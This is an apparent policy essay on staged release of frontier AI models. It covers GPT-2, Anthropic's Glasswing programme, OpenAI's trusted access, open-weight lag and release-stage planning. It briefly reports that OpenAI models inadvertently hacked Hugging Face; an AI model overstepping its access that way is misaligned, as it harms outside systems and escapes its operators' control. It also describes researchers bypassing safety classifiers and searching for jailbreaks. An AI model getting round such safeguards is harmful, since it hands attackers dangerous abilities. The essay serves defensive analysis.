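If terrorists carried out 1,000 ordinary attacks a year, each killing three people on average, those attacks would kill 3,000 people a year. If there were also a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills five million, that risk would add an average of 5,000 deaths a year, but there would be a 99 percent chance that a ten-year record included no such attack. A forecaster could predict every ordinary attack correctly and still miss most of the expected deaths.

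A longer record helps to rule out a high risk, but it is little use for measuring a low one. The 17 years without an attack after the WMD commission's warning are strong evidence against a 60 percent chance of an attack every five years, but they hardly help to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance. The probability of no attack in 17 years is 84 percent if the five-year risk is 5 percent and 98 percent if it is 0.5 percent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about 1.2 to 1. A tenfold difference in the risk of a catastrophe would matter a great deal to a developer.

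The people who attempt a catastrophe may also differ from those who commit ordinary attacks. Most militant groups need supporters, and CSIS argues that even Islamic State would not want large numbers of its own supporters to suffer. CSIS worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death and have no supporters to lose. Such people rarely appear in the record of how drones, cryptocurrency and propaganda have been used, so that record can't show how they would use AI.

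The obstacles are different too, because a biological attack requires a long series of steps that all have to succeed. Take the earlier example of five steps with a 50 percent chance each, which gives about 3 percent overall. Suppose AI raises the chance to 70 percent for the three steps that depend mostly on knowledge, and leaves the two practical ones alone. The project would then succeed

0.7³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.086

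or nearly 9 percent of the time. A modest improvement at several steps almost triples the risk per attempt, although the same help might make no visible difference to a stabbing.

Evidence about laboratory work is more useful than evidence about militants for judging whether AI can do this. CSIS notes that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but that hands-on skill, materials and facilities are still major constraints. The main obstacle to nuclear weapons is different. Kempkey and colleagues cite the US National Academies' conclusion that a terrorist group would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the collapse of the state itself. Militants' use of chatbots is a poor indicator of any of these.

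Early failures may also give no useful warning. Islamic State flew drones for about three years before it killed anyone with one, which gave its enemies time to notice. A group preparing a biological attack would have good reason to hide its failed attempts, so the first visible sign could be a catastrophic attack. Even repeated attempts may go largely unnoticed if, like Aum Shinrikyo's releases around Tokyo, they make nobody ill. Controlled tests of whether AI helps people through each difficult step, and monitoring for attempts to obtain the materials, would provide better evidence.

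## What has staged release achieved so far?

Developers have used staged release since at least 2019, usually without knowing who would misuse a model or when. It has given them time to build safeguards and defenders time to look for flaws. Nobody has shown that it prevented a serious attack, and outsiders can verify repairs for only a small share of the flaws found.

| Case | Who had access first | Time before wider access | Main reason for widening | Misuse on record |
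|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Everyone, but only to the smallest version | Nine months to the full model | Little misuse so far, and small gains from larger versions | Minimal, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Nine weeks to a public model of the same class | New safeguards | None of the attacks Anthropic described in September 2026 used it |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, 2026 | Verified individuals and a few organisations | About two months to thousands of people | Preparing defenders for stronger models | No figures in the April announcement |
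| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | The two companies that found them and the US government | Still restricted on 5 December | Not widened | Too recent to judge |

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to invent news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published only a small version. The Next Web quotes OpenAI calling this decision "an experiment". Later, in May, OpenAI announced that it would publish larger and larger versions, according to MIT Technology Review.

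In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, each with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The February version had 124 million, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited what the public model could do rather than who could use it. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

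OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), ranked likely misusers by skill. The lowest tier was people with few skills or resources, who might be curious or ideologically motivated. The middle tier was programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and the highest was well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The least skilled had little use for GPT-2 because running it took some programming. ChatGPT removed that obstacle in 2022, and low-skilled criminals were experimenting with it within months.

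Outside partners studied the model between stages, including researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found its text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Comparing the last two versions is a sound way to measure uplift, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can release a series of small increases without ever justifying the total increase. From the second version to the fourth, the score rose by 0.84, more than four times the final increase.

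The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on selected text. But OpenAI had seen minimal evidence of actual misuse when it released the full model in November 2019.

Critics called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and later events partly support their view that the company overstated the danger. By September 2020 the full model had been free to download for ten months, yet the Russian operation behind Peace Data was still relying on freelance journalists. If GPT-2 had been a good substitute for paid writers, a propaganda operation should have been among the first to use it. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, though, because machine-written text is hard to recognise.

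Staging also depends on keeping the model secure until the last stage. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights (parameters) afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to secure their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in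 credits for the work.

The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Most of these organisations provided critical infrastructure such as power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that other companies would probably have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

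A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards were now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

The two June statements are hard to reconcile completely, but part of the explanation is probably that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. These rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but with most requests about biology and chemistry.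 Biologists were therefore affected much more often than the average user, though many of them presumably had harmless questions.

Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

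### Three days of general release

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

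Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

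The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the withdrawal prevented any harm.

Anthropic has widened access to most of the model's abilities, but after eight months it still reserves the most dangerous ones for selected users. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

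Restricting who can use a model does not prevent accidents inside a lab. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and no outside criminal or militant needed access for this to happen. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

### Did Mythos Preview need restricting?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, much as they had accused OpenAI in 2019. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills, both of which an attacker usually needs.

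For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests.

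The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, the version partners received completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a lot of new money for such searches, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

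Epoch AI's review therefore supports the case for Glasswing better on keeping the model from attackers than on giving it to defenders. If Anthropic had released the model without safeguards in April, attackers would have gained a much better tool for writing exploits. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and for that they may have needed the money more than exclusive access to the model. They did benefit from its low rate of false alarms, because people have to check every report.

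### How many flaws did defenders fix?

Early access protects people only if someone fixes the flaws the model finds. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered a critical review by VulnCheck. After seven months, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

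By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6 percent. The 4 percent figure is fairer, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and Anthropic had presumably not yet reported most of the other findings.

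The trend is more worrying than either percentage, because between September and November Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. It also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrew 419. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source software. Each bad report takes time volunteers could have spent on a real flaw.

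In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) objected that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum for the whole project. Companies with paid security teams probably repaired their software much faster than volunteers did, but outsiders can't check how much faster.

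The patch counts also suggest that repairs had little to do with when Anthropic widened access. The Next Web reported in May that Anthropic had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source projects and that maintainers had patched 97 of them. About nine in ten were still open only weeks before Fable 5 came out. Because a Mythos-class model could still find most of these flaws, the general release depended on the classifiers working.

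Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to the company, and attackers had exploited two of them. At the 1.4 percent exploitation rate for all flaws recorded in 2026, we would expect about six. Defenders may have fixed the others first, or attackers may not have wanted them. The difference is also small enough to be partly chance.

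### OpenAI's verified defenders

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users abilities it withholds from the general public. Individuals must pass identity checks, and a few organisations get more permissive models. OpenAI says members still may not create malware, steal data or test other people's systems without permission.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had done roughly that when it chose its partners, and a small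 hospital or a lone software maintainer had little chance of being among the first 50.

A larger programme reaches more defenders but is also more likely to admit an attacker. If one in every 1,000 people who pass the checks is malicious, a programme with 50 members has about a 5 percent chance of including at least one malicious person. With 5,000 members, the chance is over 99 percent. Glasswing's partners are large organisations with many employees, so its risk was higher than that of a programme with 50 individual members. OpenAI can limit the damage by monitoring members, and it warned that customers who don't let it see their conversations might get less access.

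The companies' methods have since become more alike. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

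These programmes have given people access to models, but there is little record of the results. OpenAI said in April that its code-checking tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 217, because the two companies' counts cover different software. OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many applicants had been rejected or how many members had been caught misusing a model, figures that would show whether the checks work.

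### Weaknesses without names

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld discoveries as well as models. They said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

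The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them, and users have to change to other algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

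Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them let other experts check the work at little risk.

Outsiders can't check the December findings in the same way, and the official warnings differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate.

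Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI made it separately, which suggests that a third company could too, although these two have more computing power and better models than most. The time between their discoveries would help estimate how long the secret might last, but it is among the details they are withholding. Other researchers, including hostile ones, also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, but the companies evidently judged that warning defenders mattered more.

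### The missing comparison

The same model can't be released both in stages and all at once, so nobody can compare the two outcomes directly. If little misuse follows a staged release, at least two explanations are possible: the staging worked, or the model was never very dangerous.

A single staged release without serious misuse is only weak evidence that staging works. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model all at once leads to serious misuse 10 percent of the time, and that staging, if it works, halves this to 5 percent. The chance of seeing no serious misuse after a staged release is then 95 percent if staging works and 90 percent if it does nothing, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take more than 50 such releases, all without serious misuse.

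The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released widely without causing the catastrophe that some people feared from Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits and had its own safeguards, so we can't tell from its release what an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have caused.

If Fable 5 had been helping attackers, attacks should have fallen when it became unavailable for 19 days in June and risen when it came back. But even a careful count would probably have found no such change, because the public had used the model for only three days before the suspension and attackers still had every other model.

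Glasswing's expansion offers a better test. About 150 organisations joined eight weeks after the first 50, so researchers could compare how quickly the two groups fixed serious flaws in April and May, when only the first group had access to the model. They would need each group's record from before April, because Anthropic started with some of the world's largest software companies, which were probably already faster at fixing flaws. They would also have to separate the effect of the model from that of the free credits.

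A developer with more qualified applicants than places could measure the benefit of early access more reliably by choosing participants at random. The applicants who missed out would serve as the comparison group until the next expansion. Giving them the same credits to spend on an older model would show how much of the benefit came from early access to the new one.

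## How should a lab set the stages of a release?

Nobody has measured how much staging reduces misuse, but a developer can still work out when a restricted stage could help. This depends mainly on two lengths of time, both counted from the day the first defenders get the model. D is the time defenders need to prepare for a new ability, and L is the time until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, from a rival's model or an open-weight one.

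If the restricted stage lasts S months, then

head start = the smaller of S and L

shortfall = D − head start (or zero, if the head start is longer than D)

When D is shorter than L, the stage should last about as long as D. A shorter stage leaves defenders unprepared, and a longer one keeps the model from ordinary users for little gain in safety. When D is longer than L, extending the stage beyond L achieves little, because attackers can use the other model. Staging alone then leaves a shortfall of at least D − L. To close it, somebody has to speed up the defenders, delay the rival models or keep the dangerous ability out of all of them.

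This model of staged release is crude. Defenders prepare gradually, so a stage shorter than D still has some value. A rival's AI model also ends the head start only if attackers can get the ability from it, which they may be unable to do if the rival hosts the model and has good safeguards.

### How an ability spreads

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a leading developer's advantage in any one ability is temporary. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, training a model to a given standard costs less, so more organisations can afford it (the access effect). The richest developers also get more from their budgets (the performance effect), so they tend to reach new abilities first and stay ahead, while their older abilities spread to everyone else.

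L depends much more on when a company that can afford to train a model publishes its weights than on what attackers can pay, because criminals can use published weights without training the model themselves. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Training the same model would cost about $111 million after two years and $12 million after four, which is still too much for most criminals.

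Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to stop abilities from spreading is a poor strategy, and that society should use the buffer to become more resilient. The buffer is roughly L, so her advice works best when D is no longer than L.

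### How long is L?

The best evidence on L comes from comparisons of open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first public closed model to score at least as high on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

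Epoch AI has its own index of general ability, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Two other estimates cover only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry combines other tests into an index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight lag |
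|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, several leading models at launch | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

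The gap between public and private tests may mean that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones, which would make L look too short. The estimates may also be too short because they start from a closed model's public release, and labs may have had equally good private models earlier. But a developer that wrongly plans for a long L will leave defenders exposed, so it makes sense to plan for the short end of the range.

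A model's lag in general ability can be a poor guide to its lag in a particular ability. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, was 95 days behind in general ability at launch. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American hacking evaluation, where the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. A developer inferring K3's hacking skill from its general score would have greatly underestimated L.

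That reassurance lasted only until 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new version had matched Anthropic's model on three simulated networks. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June, so L for this ability was just under five months.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one. Defenders with a four-month head start today may therefore have to prepare for a bigger jump in ability than they did with a longer one in 2025.

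### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training material and practice exercises while trying to preserve its general programming skill.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

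Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models could do in cyberspace. It narrowly succeeded on its own test, where DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, above the released version of K3.1 Pro and below the uncut one. But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level in AISI's simulations, which suggests that the release did raise the limit. A likely reason is that attacks with many steps depend heavily on planning and general programming, which Moonshot had wanted to keep.

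Removing data from a model's training set probably protects for longer than training the model to refuse. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo refusals easily, much as drone owners removed DJI's geofence. Restoring missing knowledge would require more training, which takes time and money.

Open-weight developers have also begun to stage their releases. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October for use on the company's own services, 12 days before the company released the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August while it strengthened its controls and selected security partners tried the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement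 that users register for access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Two weeks may be enough to find faults in a model, but few defenders can repair their software that fast. An open-weight developer also can't withdraw weights after releasing them, so it has to do all its checks beforehand.

### How long is D?

For software flaws, D includes finding the flaw, writing a fix, distributing it and getting users to install it. AI has made the first two much faster for organisations with enough staff. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Anthropic's ledger shows that volunteer maintainers have been far slower.

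A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can help them before it protects anyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did the same for six Firefox releases before the fixes had reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release.

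D therefore ends when most users have installed the fix, not when a programmer finishes writing it. In the blog post *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that deployment is the hard part that remains now that AI can find flaws and write fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly compares a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week, with a hospital, which can't.

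Emergencies that happen at the same time also draw on the same people. After a wave of critical flaws became public in October 2026, Lambert (2026) thought that more people and money were going into repairs, but cited a report that emergency responders were under strain (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). If several models come out at once, D may be longer for each than if it had come out alone.

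### An example with software flaws

In an example with invented numbers, a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws on its first day. Large companies are responsible for fixing 600 of them and fix 200 a month. Volunteers are responsible for the other 400 and fix 40 a month. Users take another month to install each fix. An equally capable open-weight model appears after six months.

D is then four months for the companies' software and 11 months for the volunteers', while L is six months for both. The table assumes that attackers can use the model freely once the restricted stage ends.

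| Plan | When attackers get the ability | Flaws still exposed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month restricted stage | Month 3 | 520 |
| Six-month restricted stage | Month 6 | 200 |
| Nine-month restricted stage | Month 6, from the open-weight model | 200 |
| Six-month restricted stage, with funding that doubles the volunteers' speed | Month 6 | 0 |

Lengthening the stage from three months to six protects users from another 320 flaws, but extending it to nine adds no further protection by the time attackers arrive. Helping the slowest defenders works much better because it cuts D from 11 months to six. This plan has no margin for error, though, and 80 flaws would still be exposed if the open-weight model arrived a month early.

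Good safeguards would change the result, because the public could get the model without attackers gaining the ability. Attackers would have to wait for the open-weight model whatever the developer did. A lab may therefore do better to stage the release of individual abilities rather than whole models, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 to the public and kept the strongest hacking abilities for its partners. Ordinary users then don't have to wait for the slowest software maintainer.

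### An example with a biological weapon

Now suppose that a model could guide untrained people through the hardest parts of making a biological weapon. To prepare, governments would need better disease surveillance, stricter checks by suppliers, and stocks of vaccines and treatments. Say that this takes five years, that a comparable open-weight model will appear after one year, and that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent for every year in which attackers have the ability and defenders aren't ready. The total chance is

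1 − 0.99^(years of exposure)

An immediate release without safeguards means five years of exposure and a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe. A one-year restricted stage lowers this to 3.9 percent. A five-year stage lowers it no further, because the open-weight model still appears after a year. If developers and governments could delay comparable open-weight models until the end of the third year, and the developer held its own model back for as long, the chance would fall to 2 percent.

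These figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows the real annual risk, and AISI warns that its estimates of the open-weight lag in hacking can't be used to infer the lag in other abilities. But the conclusion holds for a wide range of numbers as long as D is several times L. The developer should keep this ability from the general public indefinitely, even after a rival has released something similar, because a second or easier source would still increase the number of people who might try.

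Lengthening L takes cooperation, because each developer controls only its own model. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web. Open models are the most likely to end a head start. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting tools that find flaws automatically, InternetUA reports. Such rules could lengthen L considerably if they applied to downloadable weights.

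### Whom to admit and what to watch

The first places should go to the people who can shorten D the most. In the software example, these are the volunteers, although the companies would probably be easier to vet and quicker to report good results. A developer could rank applicants by how many people depend on their software or service and how far behind they are with repairs. It should offer money and staff along with access, since a volunteer who already has too many reports to handle will not benefit from a model that produces more.

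The adoption record suggests watching for fraud and sexual abuse first, because fraudsters and hobbyists making fake pornography were the earliest recorded misusers of generative AI. They need little preparation and can make many attempts, so a developer could learn within weeks whether its safeguards against them work. It could give fraud investigators and child protection charities early access so they can help design those safeguards. However, these crimes are a poor guide to rarer dangers, so a month with little fraud is no reason to relax restrictions on biology.

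Developers also need to test their safeguards against trained groups as well as the lone novices people commonly worry about. Former Boko Haram members described trained specialists who used accounts with several AI companies. A realistic test would therefore include a coached team and untrained individuals, and would give each of them both the new model and the best one already available to the public. The testers would use harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for misuse.

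Here are some invented results from such a test, out of 20 tasks:

| Testers | Best public model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 2 completed | 2 completed |
| Coached team | 8 completed | 14 completed |

A test with only untrained individuals would find no uplift, but the coached team completes six more tasks with the new model, and that should worry the developer. The same test can check whether monitoring recognises that several accounts belong to one group. If a group spreads its work across companies, each company may see too little to become suspicious, so companies would need a lawful way to share information about suspected violent users.

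### When to widen and when to stop

Setting a release date in advance makes planning easier, but waiting doesn't prepare anyone by itself. A lab should therefore decide when to widen access based on what defenders have accomplished and how well safeguards work. One possible set of stages follows.

| Who has access | Condition for the next stage | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, government testers and outside specialists | They have measured uplift over the best public model | The model gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons, and safeguards don't reliably block it |
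| Defenders with the most to repair | Users have installed fixes for an agreed share of the serious flaws | Somebody steals the model, or a defender's account is behind an attack |
| Vetted professionals | Coached teams can't get dangerous help through the public safeguards | Misuse is more common than the developer said it would accept |
| The general public, without the most dangerous abilities | For each remaining ability, defenders are ready or restriction no longer reduces risk | A new technique defeats the safeguards and adds real uplift |

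The developer should publish the conditions before the first stage begins. It will face commercial pressure to call the evidence good enough, and outsiders can't judge its decision if they see the conditions only afterwards. Anthropic's two statements in June 2026 about whether adequate safeguards existed would have been easier to assess against published conditions.

Dates are still useful as deadlines for review. If a stage reaches its planned length and defenders have made little progress, the developer should find out why before extending it, because a longer stage won't help people who lack the money or staff to make repairs. A rival's release should also prompt a review. Once attackers have a hacking ability from another source, restricting it mainly hurts defenders outside the programme, so the developer should admit them quickly. AISI's tests show that other sources can be cheap.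 One full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

Low misuse during a restricted stage is weak evidence that wider access would be safe. The developer chose the users because they seemed trustworthy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the public would do. Tests of the safeguards are better evidence, if the testers had enough time, skill and money to resemble a serious attacker.

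### Objections to restricted access

Vetting tends to favour large firms and rich countries, which have lawyers, security staff and existing relationships with AI companies. A hospital in a poor country may not hear about the programme. In the software example, excluding the volunteers would also leave their 400 flaws for attackers to find, so widening access would mostly improve both fairness and security. Developers could reserve places for small organisations and let national cybersecurity agencies or professional bodies vouch for them. Some bias would probably remain, because checking an unfamiliar applicant in a distant country takes more work and gives a less certain answer.

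People who don't get access can turn to open-weight models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated and that companies shouldn't publish dangerous abilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The case supports giving defenders wide access, but not necessarily publishing the weights, since vetted access to a hosted model could have served the same purpose if Hugging Face had already had it.

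Another objection is that secrecy weakens security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain that security specialists long ago stopped relying on hidden designs as their main protection. Openness lets many people find faults and helps other designers learn what to avoid. But these specialists usually favour coordinated disclosure over publishing everything at once. The person who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, then publishes it after a delay.

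A restricted stage can work in the same way if it has an end and the developer publishes what it learns. The developer could release its test results, its conditions for widening access and the number of flaws repaired, while keeping unpatched flaws secret. Those flaws may not stay secret for long. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a programmer's report that an AI agent found an exploit from little more than a rumour of a flaw. A developer that announces a discovery too early could therefore shorten L without giving defenders anything they can act on.

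Slow misuse is harder to deal with. Just over two years passed between Islamic State's first known drone footage and its first known killing with a drone, and no commercial developer will wait that long at every stage. Suppose that the people who will eventually misuse a model take two years on average to do so, and that their waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The share who act within *t* years is

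1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)

which is 12 percent after three months and 39 percent after a year. Even if the stage included all of these people, a three-month trial would miss nearly nine in ten. A longer stage helps only a little. The better answer is to keep monitoring after general release and to keep the ability to narrow access again. Only the developer of a hosted model can do this, so slow misuse is a stronger argument against publishing weights than against a short restricted stage.

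Finally, a model can do harm without being released, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. An insider could misuse an internal model, a spy could steal it, and the company could use its abilities without competitors or the public knowing about them. Outside specialists also have fewer chances to find its faults. Internal use should therefore count as the first stage of release, with its own access controls, monitoring and conditions for stopping. If the developer can't contain the model well enough for internal use, it should stop running the model until it can, because keeping the model from customers doesn't solve the problem.
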